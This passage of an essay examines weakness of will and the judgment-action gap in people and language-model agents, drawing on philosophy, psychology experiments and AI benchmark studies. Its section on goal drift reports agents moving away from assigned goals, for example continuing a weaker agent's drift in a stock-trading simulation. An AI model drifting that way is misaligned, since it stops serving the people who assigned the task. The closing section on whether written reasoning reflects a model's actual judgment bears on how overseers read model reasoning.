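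Messerli and colleagues explain this ranking with requirements of rationality. A person should not intend one thing while valuing another more highly, and she should intend what she judges she ought to do. These two requirements produce the ranking if the second carries more weight. The researchers add a third requirement, that a person should not value anything above what she judges she ought to do. They claim that the ranking then follows from simply counting the requirements each person satisfies.

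Their count seems to be mistaken. They say that someone who watches the film but values the letter more violates all three requirements, but she satisfies the added one, because she values nothing above what she ought to do. They also say that someone who writes the letter but values the film more satisfies the added requirement, but she violates it. On the correct count, everyone satisfies exactly one requirement except the person who values the letter more and writes it, so the ranking still depends on giving the requirements different weights.

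The researchers trace all three requirements to one theory, which says that attitudes are irrational together if they cannot all succeed. For example, they hold that an intention to watch the film fully succeeds only if no better option is available, while a judgment that writing is better is correct only if a better option is available. The two attitudes therefore cannot both succeed.

These results count against the view that people assess rationality by coherence alone, but they give Arpaly little support. A participant who wrote the letter while valuing the film more presumably still judged that she ought to write it, whereas Huck and Emily have no conscious judgment in favour of what they do. The ratings also concern imagined choices, and they cannot show whether people do better or worse by acting against their judgment.

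### A belief kept against the agent's own assessment

If an agent went against its judgment mainly when the judgment was wrong, luck would be a poor explanation for its right actions. Agolli describes how this could happen with beliefs. An AI agent examines a software library and soundly infers that attackers could exploit one of its functions. A reliable evaluator then warns, without finding any error, that investigations like this one are usually defective. The agent's *self-assessment*, Agolli's term for the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning. If the agent still believes its conclusion, it shows *epistemic akrasia*, which is believing something while also believing one's evidence does not justify it.

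A designer could prevent this with a *veto*, a rule that withdraws every conclusion the self-assessment rejects. The veto is a good policy for an agent that cannot tell accurate warnings from misleading ones. Suppose 1,000 conclusions receive warnings, and 900 of them rest on defective reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. The agent gains 1 point for keeping a sound conclusion and loses 1 for keeping a defective one. It scores 0 if it withdraws them all and −800 if it keeps them all.

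Now suppose the agent also has an internal signal, which is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the defective ones. The signal affects which conclusions the agent keeps, but the agent cannot use it in its self-assessment. If the agent keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 sound ones and 45 defective ones and scores 50. The rule has the same form as the one for reopening decisions. The agent should keep a conclusion with the signal if the ratio of the signal's frequency in sound cases to its frequency in defective ones exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the odds against a warned conclusion being sound, multiplied by the loss from keeping a defective conclusion and divided by the gain from keeping a sound one. Here the ratio is 19 and the threshold is 9, so the agent should keep the conclusions with the signal.

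Agolli then gives the self-assessment some evidence of its own, such as the result of a fallible check. It now approves 39 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, and 38 of these are sound. It rejects the other 101, of which 57 are sound and 44 defective. A veto would remove all 101 and reduce the agent's score from 50 to 37.

This happens even though the self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. The veto changes the outcome only when the self-assessment rejects a conclusion the agent would otherwise keep, and in those 101 cases the self-assessment is wrong more often than right. Its overall accuracy is therefore not enough to justify giving it a veto.

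A disagreement between an agent's conclusion and its self-assessment does not show which is wrong. Agolli imagines two groups of 1,000 warned cases. In each group, the agent keeps 140 conclusions that its self-assessment rejects. In the first group, 95 of the 140 are sound, so letting the self-assessment veto them would lose 50 points. In the second, only 45 are sound, so the veto would save 50. Rewarding the agent when its conclusions and self-assessments agree would not solve the problem, because it could earn the reward by approving whatever it kept.

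Agolli proposes an alternative, *Comparative Authority*. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, it has a reason to examine the conclusion, but not automatically to withdraw it. Before letting the self-assessment force a withdrawal, a designer needs evidence that this would make the agent better at telling sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. The self-assessment must also be correctable by reliable information that guides what the agent keeps, but it must not merely repeat the agent's conclusions.

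In the example, checking is worthwhile for the rejected conclusions but not for the approved ones. Suppose a correct report earns 1 point, a defective one loses 1, and the agent gives up 0.2 points to find out whether the reasoning behind a report was sound. Reporting the 101 rejected conclusions unchecked would earn 13 points, while checking them first would earn 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. The 39 approved conclusions would earn 37 points unchecked and only 30.2 checked.

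An agent can therefore be epistemically akratic while following the best policy available to it, but the policy does not depend on the akrasia. Agolli acknowledges that if the self-assessment could draw on the signal, or on information about how reliably the agent keeps sound conclusions, all 140 would pass. The agent would then keep the same conclusions without conflict.

It is also uncertain whether any current system has such a signal. Agolli cites Orgad and colleagues, who found that a classifier reading a language model's internal states could detect the model's errors better than the model could when asked. But they measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound, and they did not show that a model uses such information to decide what to keep after a credible warning.

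### From belief to action

Agolli's agent does not show a gap between judgment and action, because keeping a belief is not an action. To extend the argument to action, we need a second process that can move the agent to act and that carries information its verdict lacks. The agent must also be able to follow its verdict. Otherwise the problem is incapacity, as it may be for Huck.

We also need a way to determine which side was right. In Agolli's example, we can check both the signal and the self-assessment against the facts. We can do something similar for Emily if her ultimate goal is a career that suits her, because her later life will show whether quitting helped. Huck's case is harder. He reasons well enough from the principles he accepts, but the principles are wrong, so a signal that detected only defective reasoning would not protect Jim. By Huck's own standard, he makes another mistake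 every time he helps Jim, so a record scored by that standard would show that his feelings are unreliable. Anyone who counts them as reliable is using a standard that Huck rejects.

Finally, mistakes in action may do more harm than mistakes in belief. Agolli's agent can keep a belief while it waits for a check, but some actions are irreversible, and waiting may itself do harm. Huck, for example, cannot put off answering the armed men. If the loss from a defective conclusion were twice the gain from a sound one, the threshold in Agolli's example would rise from 9 to 18, and the signal would only just justify acting. At three times the gain, the threshold would be 27 and the signal would not be enough. Agolli accordingly allows that a negative self-assessment may have more authority over what an agent does than over what it believes. The agent that found the vulnerability could go on believing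 that it exists while postponing any irreversible step.

### When full authority is worth having

If a designer makes an agent act only on its best judgment, the agent will always follow that judgment, even when it is unsound. Under this design, Uncle Bob would become a fanatic and Huck would turn Jim in.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on the occasions when an impulse opposes the judgment. Let *r* be the proportion of these on which the judgment is right, *L* the loss from acting against a right judgment, and *M* the loss from acting on a wrong one. Giving the judgment full authority is better than letting the impulse win if

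*rL* > (1 − *r*)*M*.

Suppose Ruth makes 1,000 judgments and 50 of them are wrong. Impulses oppose her judgment 100 times, and her judgment is right in 80 of those cases. She loses 2 units each time she acts against a right judgment. She could also check her judgment whenever an impulse opposes it, which loses her 0.5 units each time and always reveals whether the judgment is right. The table shows her total losses if she loses 5 units or 10 each time she acts on a wrong judgment.

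| Design | Wrong judgments cost 5 | Wrong judgments cost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The impulse always wins | 310 | 460 |
| The judgment always wins | 250 | 500 |
| She checks every conflict | 200 | 350 |

Ruth's judgment is right 95% of the time in both columns, but only in the first is giving it full authority better than letting the impulse win. Checking does best in both, and it leaves no gap between judgment and action, because she changes her judgment whenever she finds it is wrong. As with divided agents, the optimality claim would need a reason why the missing information cannot reach the judgment easily or in time.

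Giving an agent's judgment full authority over its actions is most useful when wrong judgments do little harm and the impulses that oppose them carry little information. Ruth can learn almost nothing about her report from a craving that appears whenever a film is about to start. But full authority is dangerous when a wrong judgment could do great and lasting harm, especially if the agent's feelings or habits have often been right when they opposed its judgment.

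When an agent revises its ultimate standard, its habits lag behind. This is a drawback if the new standard is better. But if the revision was a mistake, the old habits may be the only thing that keeps the agent from acting on it, since the agent cannot detect the mistake by applying the new standard. A designer might therefore let a new standard govern only small, reversible actions until there is independent evidence that it is an improvement.

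## What experiments show about persistence and flexibility in people

To spend her evening well, Ruth has to ignore the film but stop writing if the client calls. *Cognitive stability* is the ability to keep to a task despite distraction, and *cognitive flexibility* is the ability to change tasks when circumstances change. Many psychologists have thought that the two conflict because whatever shields a current goal from distraction also makes it harder to switch when switching is right. This is the *stability-flexibility hypothesis*. If it were true of every possible agent, an agent could become less distractible only by becoming more rigid.

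### One setting for focus and switching

Psychologists usually test the hypothesis with *task switching*. A person sees a coloured shape and a cue telling her which feature to respond to. If the cue is "colour", she presses the left button for red and the right button for green. If it is "shape", she presses left for round and right for square. A red circle calls for the left button under either cue, but the correct button for a red square depends on the cue. The *congruency effect* is how much slower or less accurate she is when the two features call for different buttons than when they call for the same one, so a small effect indicates stability. The *switch cost* is how much slower or less accurate she is when the task changes than when it repeats, so a small switch cost indicates flexibility.

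Musslick, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints associated with cognitive control and the stability-flexibility dilemma*, simulated such an experiment with a small neural network. It has one control unit for each task. A unit's input is its own previous activity, minus the other unit's previous activity, plus 1 if the cue calls for its task. The network averages this input over time, with a weight of 0.9 on the newest value, and converts the average *x* into an activity between 0 and 1:

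activity = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*gx*)).

The number *g* is called the *gain*. When the gain is high, one unit is almost fully active and the other almost silent. Lowering it brings their activities closer together.

When the two features require different buttons, the response depends on the activity of the cued task's unit minus that of the other unit. If the difference is zero, the network chooses at random, and if it is negative, the network tends to press the button for the old task. With one update per trial, the equations give these differences.

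| Trial | Gain of 1 | Gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long after the last switch | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| First after a switch | 0.00 | −0.49 |
| Second after a switch | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Third after a switch | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The high-gain network is much better focused once it has settled, but it needs three trials to favour the new task, because the old task's unit was so active that it keeps suppressing the new task's unit after the cue has changed.

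In their simulations, Musslick and colleagues varied the gain from 0.1 to 3. Networks with a higher gain had smaller congruency effects and better overall performance, but larger switch costs. The researchers then varied how often the task changed, from 10% to 90% of the time, and found that the gain that gave the highest accuracy was lower when the task changed more often. They suggest that this may explain why people do not concentrate as hard as they could even on a task they have chosen, since full concentration would leave them stuck when the task changed.

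A network of this kind performs best when it is somewhat distractible, which is similar to the optimality claim. But a network that responds slowly to a red square has not acted against any judgment. The simulation also has the trade-off built in, because a single gain controls both focus and switching. Only experiments can show whether people work that way.

Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, compare systems, natural or artificial, on four properties: performance, efficiency (using few resources), robustness (withstanding disturbance) and flexibility (coping with varied inputs). The stability-flexibility dilemma is a trade-off between robustness and flexibility, while the choice between speed and accuracy is one between efficiency and performance. They expect that improving a system in one way will typically make it worse in another. But an agent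 might become both more stable and more flexible by using more energy or machinery, losing efficiency instead. The scheme therefore gives a reason to look for a trade-off between stability and flexibility, but does not prove that it is unavoidable.

### Varying the two demands separately

If a single setting governs stability and flexibility, anything that makes people more stable should also make them less flexible. Raphael Geddert and Tobias Egner tested this in experiments published in 2022. Across blocks of trials, they separately varied the share of trials with conflicting features and the share that required a switch. Frequent conflict should encourage people to concentrate, and frequent switching should encourage them to stay ready for a change. People adapted in both ways, but independently. They handled conflict better in blocks with more of it without getting worse at switching,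 and they switched more easily in blocks with more switches without getting worse at handling conflict. A replication that controlled for effects of the immediately preceding trials gave the same result, although stability and flexibility did trade off from trial to trial in some contexts.

*Modeling of control over task switching and cross-task interference* (Geddert, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2025) compared models of the decision process behind such results. Models with separate settings for stability and flexibility reproduced the data, while those with a single setting did not. This is stronger evidence than finding no effect in the averages, because an effect might have been too small to detect.

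But other researchers have found the opposite. In *Control dilemma* (2023), people became more stable and less flexible as the proportion of distractors rose, and a model with one setting fitted better than a model with two. The study used a new version of the task, and the method may well affect the result. Egner seems to accept this, since his 2026 talk with Moretti and Koch is titled *Do Cognitive Stability and Flexibility Trade off? It Depends on How You Ask*.

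Mayr and Grätz (2024) review the evidence for a general tradeoff between stability and flexibility in *Does cognitive control have a general stability/flexibility tradeoff problem?* and conclude that it is surprisingly weak for so general an idea. Some findings do fit. Switch costs are larger just after a trial with conflict, as expected if conflict makes people concentrate harder on the current task. People also often find it harder to switch from a difficult task to an easy one than the reverse. For example, naming the ink colour of a printed word takes strong concentration because reading the word is automatic, and this concentration may carry over when the task changes to reading.

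Mayr's laboratory, however, found the same asymmetry even when nothing could carry over directly from the difficult task to the easy one. People did the two tasks in separate blocks, with occasional interruptions for arithmetic. The interruptions slowed them more when they returned to the easy task than when they returned to the difficult one. The difference disappeared in people who had never done the difficult task. Mayr and Grätz infer that the interference came from long-term memories of the competing task rather than from a lingering general state of concentration.

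They also describe brain recordings that detected a combined representation of the rule, the stimulus and the response on each trial. The stronger this representation was, the faster the person responded, but the harder it was to stop the action or to reuse part of the combination on the next trial. A strong representation of the rule alone also made people faster, but had no such effect on the next trial. So there is a trade-off here, but it concerns commitment to a particular action, not a person's general readiness to change course.

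In another experiment from the laboratory, an eye tracker recorded whether people glanced at the feature relevant to the other task. On trials when they did not, they were better at both resisting interference and switching, rather than gaining in one at the expense of the other. Mayr and Grätz compare the tasks a person has in mind to places on a map. When the map is sharp, the person is less likely to confuse one place with another and can find the one she wants more quickly. They warn that few studies analyse speed and accuracy together, so a person's decision to be more careful could hide a trade-off between resisting interference and switching, or look like one.

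Recent studies have not settled whether stability and flexibility trade off against each other. *The Dynamics of Stability and Flexibility* (2025) models people who had to remember an occasional extra task while working under time pressure, and its results fit the view that the two may be independent. In a dissertation at Dresden, Marie Bartossek found that shifts in individuals' stability and flexibility only partly supported a trade-off.

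Deciding to be more flexible may not be enough. *Adapting to the flexibility-stability trade-off through experience, not instructions* reports four experiments in which researchers asked 650 people to adopt either a flexible or a stable strategy for keeping several tasks in mind. As the title indicates, experience changed how people worked and instructions did not. Reward can also change how often people choose to switch tasks. *Balancing Cognitive Flexibility and Stability* (2026) describes an experiment by Braem in which people who had earned more for switching later switched more often when they could choose freely.

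### Commitment to longer goals

A trial in these experiments takes a second or two, and the participant has nothing invested in either task, whereas Ruth's report takes all evening and she has three pages by nine o'clock. Eleanor Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) studied goals that, like Ruth's, are reached gradually, in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*. (This Holton is a psychologist, not the philosopher who writes about resolutions.) Participants filled fishing nets with octopus, crab or fish. On each turn they saw how much of each was on offer and chose one. They earned a reward only for a full net, and a net could hold only one kind of seafood, so anyone who switched had to throw away their catch. The amounts on offer changed slowly but sometimes jumped.

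Suppose a net with room for 100 units already contains 60 units of octopus. If octopus now comes in at 5 units a turn and crab at 20, finishing with octopus takes eight more turns and starting again with crab takes five, so the participant should empty the net.

The 30 healthy participants generally understood this. A model that accounted for possible future offers predicted their choices better than simple rules did. But they stuck with the current goal longer than they should have according to the model, and this bias grew as the net filled up. As they got closer to finishing, they paid less attention to how good the alternatives were, but remained more sensitive to a fall in what the current goal offered.

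The researchers also flashed pictures of the three kinds of seafood on a screen and asked participants where each had appeared. People remembered the position of their current goal best, even though they knew that this task had no effect on later offers. Those whose attention favoured the current goal most, by this measure, also tended to over-persist most, with a correlation of 0.50. With 30 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.17 and 0.73, but the result fits what the stability-flexibility hypothesis predicts for longer goals.

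Brain scans linked both tendencies to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Activity there tracked progress towards the goal even between decisions, and people whose activity tracked it more strongly also over-persisted more. To find out whether the region contributes to persistence, the researchers gave the task to 23 patients with brain damage in various places. Damage predicted weaker persistence in only one area, within the same region. The five patients with damage there filled each net about three quarters of a turn faster than the other patients and did no worse than healthy people of the same age. Their choices were also no more random, so they had not simply lost track of the task.

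Five patients are very few, and the researchers compared their performance after seeing where the damage mattered. The task also favours these patients, because most people persist too long in it, so anything that moderately weakens persistence will improve the score. Holton and colleagues point out that focusing on one goal is probably useful outside the laboratory, where switching has its own disadvantages and there are more distractions. The same patients might give up too early on an everyday task such as writing a report.

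Having to throw away the catch might itself make people reluctant to switch, since many hate to waste what they have already put in. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) removed this loss in *Building momentum*. Their participants collected three kinds of tokens and earned points for each complete set of seven. They could switch to another set at any time without losing their tokens, and return to the first set later. In each block of 30 rounds, one kind of token was easier to get than the others, and the easy kind changed with every new block.

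Suppose a participant has five tokens of one kind, with a 20% chance of another each round, and two tokens of a second kind, with an 80% chance. She needs ten rounds on average to complete the first set, but only about six to complete the second. Participants tended to favour the fuller set even where a program that planned ahead would have chosen another. They completed fewer sets than the program and did little or no better than a rule of always working on the fullest set. In a further experiment, the researchers told participants how much the chances differed in each block, but not which kind was the easy one. This reduced the bias towards the fuller set but did not remove it.

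Aenugu and O'Doherty explain the bias by *momentum*, the fraction of a goal already completed multiplied by the current rate of progress. A set with three of its seven tokens and a 20% chance per round has a momentum of 3/7 × 0.2, or about 0.09. An empty set with an 80% chance has a momentum of zero, although it would take fewer than 9 rounds to complete, compared with 20 for the first set. Their full model estimates the rate of progress from experience and adds a separate bias for each goal, so people can still start something new. This model fitted participants' choices better than models of imperfect planning or of mere reluctance to switch. With the announcements, however, 42% of participants were better fitted by a model in which a person finds the goal with the best current chances and perseveres with it. These participants also did better at the task.

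Following momentum requires much less computation than looking ahead. In simulations, it did almost as well as planning when the chances drifted gradually, but it fell behind when they reversed suddenly. People may therefore persist too long because they follow a rule that suits a bounded agent in a slowly changing world. Aenugu's thesis *Building agency*, defended in May 2026, extends the account to subgoals and suggests that switch costs may also arise from the dynamics of commitment to a goal.

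### What was measured and what was not

None of these results measures how often people are weak-willed. A person with a large switch cost does the task she means to do, only more slowly or with more mistakes. Someone who keeps filling a net with octopus departs from the researchers' model of what is best, but she may be acting on a mistaken judgment that octopus is the best choice. If she has concluded that she ought to switch to crab and keeps fishing for octopus anyway, she is akratic, and her akrasia makes her too rigid. The researchers did not ask participants which of these descriptions was true of them.

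Abandoned goals are no better as a measure of weakness of will. Holton and colleagues use "temptation" for the pull of a better offer, and yielding to it was often correct in their task. Ruth's film tempts her in a different sense, because she judges it worse than the report.

Aenugu and O'Doherty came closest to recording participants' judgments. Every third round, they asked participants which set they were pursuing. In the next round, participants chose a card for that set between 73% and 80% of the time, depending on the experiment. A participant could choose a different card without acting against her judgment, because the goal she is pursuing is not the same as her judgment about which card is best to pick now. For example, she might try another kind of token to see whether her chances had improved, and then return to her goal. The researchers expected such detours and also suspect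 that some people answered carelessly.

To test this directly, experimenters would have to ask participants for their verdicts. They could modify the token game so that, before some choices, each participant says which card it would be best to pick, all things considered, and how sure she is. Occasionally, a card for another set would come with a small immediate pleasure, such as a few seconds of a funny video, which she had earlier judged not worth the delay. On other rounds, the chances would actually change. Asking participants again just after the choice would help distinguish those who acted against their verdict from those who had revised it. To study broken resolutions, the experimenters would also have to let participants resolve in advance to ignore the videos, and record what reason they gave if they later changed their minds.

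Asking people which card is best might change which one they pick, since they may want to seem consistent. Aenugu and O'Doherty checked for a related problem and found that 29% to 32% of all changes of card followed one of their questions, close to the one-third expected if the questions had no effect. A test of weakness of will would need the same check, along with a comparison group that nobody questioned. The choices would also have to be real, unlike the imagined ones in the study by Messerli and colleagues.

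### Whether a trade-off in averages could be removed

Even a clear trade-off between averages would not show whether an individual has to make it. Mayr and Grätz distinguish three levels of variation: between experimental conditions, within one person from moment to moment, and between people. A pattern at one level need not hold at another. The following invented figures, in milliseconds, are for one person who is attentive half the time.

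| Condition | Switch cost | Congruency effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rare switches, attentive | 160 | 40 |
| Rare switches, inattentive | 240 | 80 |
| Frequent switches, attentive | 80 | 60 |
| Frequent switches, inattentive | 160 | 100 |

Within each condition, attention lowers both her switch cost and her congruency effect. On average, though, moving from rare to frequent switches lowers her switch cost from 200 to 120 and raises her congruency effect from 60 to 80, which looks like a trade-off. If training kept her attentive throughout, she would have a switch cost of 80 and a congruency effect of 60 in the blocks with frequent switches. She would then be as stable as she used to be on average when switches were rare, with less than half the switch cost. The eye-tracking experiment suggests that attention can have this kind of effect. Most comparisons between people are also evidence against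 a trade-off. Mayr and Grätz report that people who do well on tests of stability usually do at least as well as others on tests of flexibility, though general ability might be hiding a conflict between the two.

To find a limit that training could not remove, researchers would have to train people in both persistence and flexibility, reward them for both, and show that past some point every gain in one still brought a loss in the other. That would establish a limit for human brains under that training, but another kind of agent might not share it.

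Suppose the network in the model by Musslick and colleagues cleared the past activity and average input of both control units whenever the cue changed. On the first trial after a switch, the difference in favour of the new task would be 0.44 with a gain of 3 and 0.21 with a gain of 1. The high-gain network would then be better both at keeping to a task and at leaving it. If a false alarm cleared its units needlessly, the difference in favour of its current task would fall from 0.94 to 0.44 for one trial, still slightly above the low-gain network's usual 0.40. But if it failed to detect a change of cue, it would be as stuck as before. Participants in the laboratory are given a cue for each task, whereas Ruth has to work out for herself whether anything important has changed.

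## The gap in language-model agents

A *language model* is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. It becomes an agent when other software carries out the actions it writes, such as pressing a button in a game or ordering stock. Many of these agents write out their reasoning before each action, so a researcher can compare the judgment in the reasoning with the action and count how often they differ. Researchers call a mismatch between the two the *knowing-doing gap*. Judgment and choice are harder to compare in people, because a psychologist has to ask for the judgment, and asking may change the choice.

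The term is broader than "judgment-action gap". "Knowing" can mean judging what to do, but in many of these studies it means calculating the quantities that judgment should rest on, or just describing the situation correctly.

### A correct calculation and a worse choice

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap in a *bandit* task, a game that resembles a row of slot machines. Each button pays a random amount around a fixed average that the model does not know, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much as it can. It has to weigh pressing the button that has paid best so far against trying others that might pay more. A standard method gives each button the score

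average payment so far + √(2 ln *t* ÷ *n*),

where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* the number for that button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is infinite for a button nobody has pressed, so an agent that always presses the highest-scoring button tries every button once before it repeats any.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, a model with 27 billion adjustable parameters, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button. They called its action optimal if it pressed that button, and greedy if it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. In 64 games the reasoning was correct 87% of the time. Even then, the model made the greedy choice in 58% of cases and the optimal one in only 21%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 89% for correct reasoning and 64% for greedy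 choices.)

One printed example shows how this can happen. The model had pressed the blue button four times and the green one seven times. It gave blue a score of about 1.17, green about 1.47, and every untried button an infinite score, adding that it would explore those later. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green. The model acted on its stated conclusion, but that conclusion contradicted its own scores. A person who did this would be muddled rather than weak-willed. We can't tell from the paper's scoring how many of the other cases are similar, because it compares the model's action with the calculated scores and not with its stated conclusion.

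*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a different explanation for some knowing-doing gaps. The best policy sometimes requires an agent to act at random, and language models are bad at this even when they have the right policy. This weakness cannot explain the greedy choices here, since this method never requires a random choice. The model seems to do badly because it passes over untried buttons. When Schmied and colleagues made it press each button once at the start, it played almost as well as the standard method.

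They also trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 by reinforcement learning, using the payments the models earned as rewards. Both versions then came closer to the best possible play, and in games with ten buttons the 2-billion version tried about 12 percentage points more of them. The researchers conclude that training narrows the gap, but they infer this from the better play, which is itself well supported. They made the original comparison of scores with actions on the 27-billion version, and they report no such comparison for the two smaller versions after training.

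### Stronger models and longer tasks

All three versions of Gemma 2 are small by the standards of 2026. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 as managers ordering stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Six kinds of hidden problem, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, could arise, and the model had to infer them from noisy weekly reports. With every order, it had to write down what it thought was happening.

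The researchers scored each run on a scale where 0 is the performance of a simple rule that restocks to a fixed level and ignores the reports, and 1 is the performance of a program that calculates exact probabilities from the same reports. The program also had the true odds of each kind of trouble, which the models had only in words. All four models identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. Two of them did worse than the simple rule, although they identified problems slightly faster than the other two.

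The models made mistakes in both directions, protecting too little against shortages or too much. In runs with long-lasting trouble, stock still ran out in 34% to 43% of the weeks when a model had correctly diagnosed a problem, partly because severe problems are easier to notice. The two lowest-scoring models ran out least often in such weeks, but they seem to have paid too much to do so, for example by flying goods in at $15 a unit instead of shipping them at $4. A manager who knows that the port is congested still has to work out how much to order, and he may get this wrong while doing what he judges best.

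*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) comes closer to comparing a verdict with an action. It tests whether models recognise that a task requires an outside tool, and whether they then use one. It reports the share of cases with a correct judgment and a wrong action, minus the share with a wrong judgment and a correct action. When every task needed a tool, the difference was 42.58 points for a version of the model Qwen3 that answers directly and 1.96 for a version that reasons first. Because the two kinds of mismatch offset each other, a difference near zero can mean either that mismatches were rare or that both kinds were about equally common.

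Like Aristotle's profligate, a model can have a small gap and still act badly. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that models making decisions about cancer treatment sometimes had the relevant knowledge but did not commit to a decision. This gap ranged from 3.1% to 9.1% and was largest in the most cautious models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, but only because it committed more readily, often to the wrong action.

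### Estimating what a model believes and values

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the gap without relying on the model's own account. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, a model that reasons in writing, move through a small grid where it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid at every step and chose one of four directions. They analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

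To estimate the model's beliefs, they trained classifiers to recover its position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open from the activity inside the network. To estimate its values, they looked for the values that best explained the moves it made. The gap is then

(expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the action taken),

with both expectations calculated from the estimated beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives an 80% chance to standing left of the key and a 20% chance to standing below it. Moving right is worth 5 in the first position and 1 in the second, and moving up is worth 2 and 5. Moving right has an expected value of 4.2 and moving up 2.6, so if the model moves up, the gap is 1.6.

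The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. The classifiers located the model less accurately after reasoning, identifying the exact square 13% of the time instead of 35%. A clearer picture of the grid therefore does not seem to explain the smaller gap.

But the measure compares moves with values estimated from those same moves. Okcu and colleagues estimated the values separately for the conditions with and without reasoning. The estimates predicted 45% of new moves with reasoning and 29% without it, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of the fall in the gap may therefore reflect better estimates. The method would also miss weakness of will that occurs regularly. If Ruth watched a film every evening against her judgment, anyone who inferred her values from what she did would conclude that she valued films most.

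Other evidence of the gap does not depend on interpreting a network's internal activity. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues give as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but moved that way anyway. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also finds a gap in strategic games when it uses beliefs the models stated.

### Reading correctly and acting wrongly

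In October 2026, Li, Krishnan and Padman, in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, reported a much larger comparison of 17 fast systems that choose from a list of actions without writing any reasoning, with the reasoning model GPT-6.1 as a reference. The 19,663 situations came from household simulations, text games, customer service and several other tasks. For each situation, they asked a system what to do and, in separate questions, about facts such as whether its last action had worked or what it was carrying. The six most accurate systems answered every factual question correctly in 73% to 85% of the cases where they chose the wrong action.

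This understates how useful correct reading was. GPT-6.1 answered all the factual questions correctly in 94% of situations, so about 94% of its errors would have followed correct reading even if reading had made no difference to its choices. In fact, it chose wrongly in about 10% of the situations it had read correctly and 30% of the others. Li and colleagues also worked out the consequences of each move in one set of text games, and found that 96% of the moves counted as GPT-6.1's errors after correct reading were as good as the official answer.

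Still, the fast systems' errors were far from random. In 141 situations, all 14 competent fast systems read every fact correctly but chose wrongly. Chance would have produced no such situations. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in only 40% of the 141.

To find out why, the researchers wrote 1,200 situations in which the facts they asked about determined the correct choice. A system had to apply the first of four rules whose condition held, but the relevant facts were scattered through a record of events. JEV, a commercial system, answered the factual questions almost perfectly and always chose correctly from a plain list of the facts. When it had to choose from the record, its accuracy fell to 79%. Adding its own earlier answers to the record raised it to 97%. JEV could read the facts and apply the rules, but it often failed to combine the facts when it had to do both at once.

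Irrelevant cues in the record instead drew Clef, a system with published weights, towards actions that none of the rules recommended. Removing those cues raised its accuracy by 33 points, to 92%. On household tasks, JEV often lacked the right sub-goal, such as fetching an object or heating it. Listing the facts for JEV improved its accuracy by about 5 points, while stating the next sub-goal improved it by 16. When Li and colleagues gave Gemma-4-31B both the facts and the sub-goal, it still made mistakes, mostly by taking the right kind of action on the wrong object.

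### Drifting from an assigned goal

On a long task, an agent may gradually move away from the goal it was given, which researchers call *goal drift*. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift is hard to detect and correct as it happens because each action leading to it looks plausible. For example, an agent told to cut delivery costs might collect data on deliveries, then tidy the data, and end up maintaining a database that nobody needs.

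*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent agents in a simulation where they traded stocks for a fictional hedge fund and had to maximise its profits. They kept to this goal well even under pressure to abandon it. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued to drift.

These results suggest that the agents that respond most to new context do not necessarily drift most, since the same agents resisted one kind of influence and gave in to another. A direct test would measure both how much each agent drifts over long tasks and how readily it responds to changes that matter.

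Li and colleagues ran a comparable test on single decisions. They edited one observation so that the correct action either changed (a relevant edit) or stayed the same (an irrelevant edit). In a household simulation, the systems Gemma-4-31B, Clef and Cygnet changed their choice after 91% to 96% of relevant edits and at most 11% of irrelevant ones. OpenAI Decisions changed its choice after only 64% of relevant edits, but after 20% of irrelevant ones. The more responsive systems were therefore also more stable, much as people who do well on tests of stability usually do well on tests of flexibility. However, the test covered only single edits, so it remains unclear whether responsive agents drift more over hours of work.

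An agent that drifts from its goal isn't necessarily weak-willed. It isn't akratic if each step seems best to it at the time. It has broken a resolution only if it formed an intention to withstand this sort of distraction, and it doesn't form that intention just by receiving a goal from someone else.

### Whether the written reasoning is the judgment

Comparing a model's written reasoning with its action can reveal a gap between judgment and action only if the reasoning expresses the model's judgment. Okcu and colleagues investigated this by interrupting the model at many points in its reasoning and making it choose a direction. Its preferred direction changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. Of the 753 decisions that the model announced in its reasoning, all but one had settled before the announcement, typically by more than 500 *tokens*,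 the word fragments in which a model writes.

The written reasoning does affect the model's choice, though. The researchers took the reasoning from one decision and inserted it after the description of a different one. When made to choose, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the action that matched the inserted reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the action it had originally chosen in that situation. In another test, they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. Targeted changes to the network's internal activity had much less effect. Pushing the activity towards a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size.

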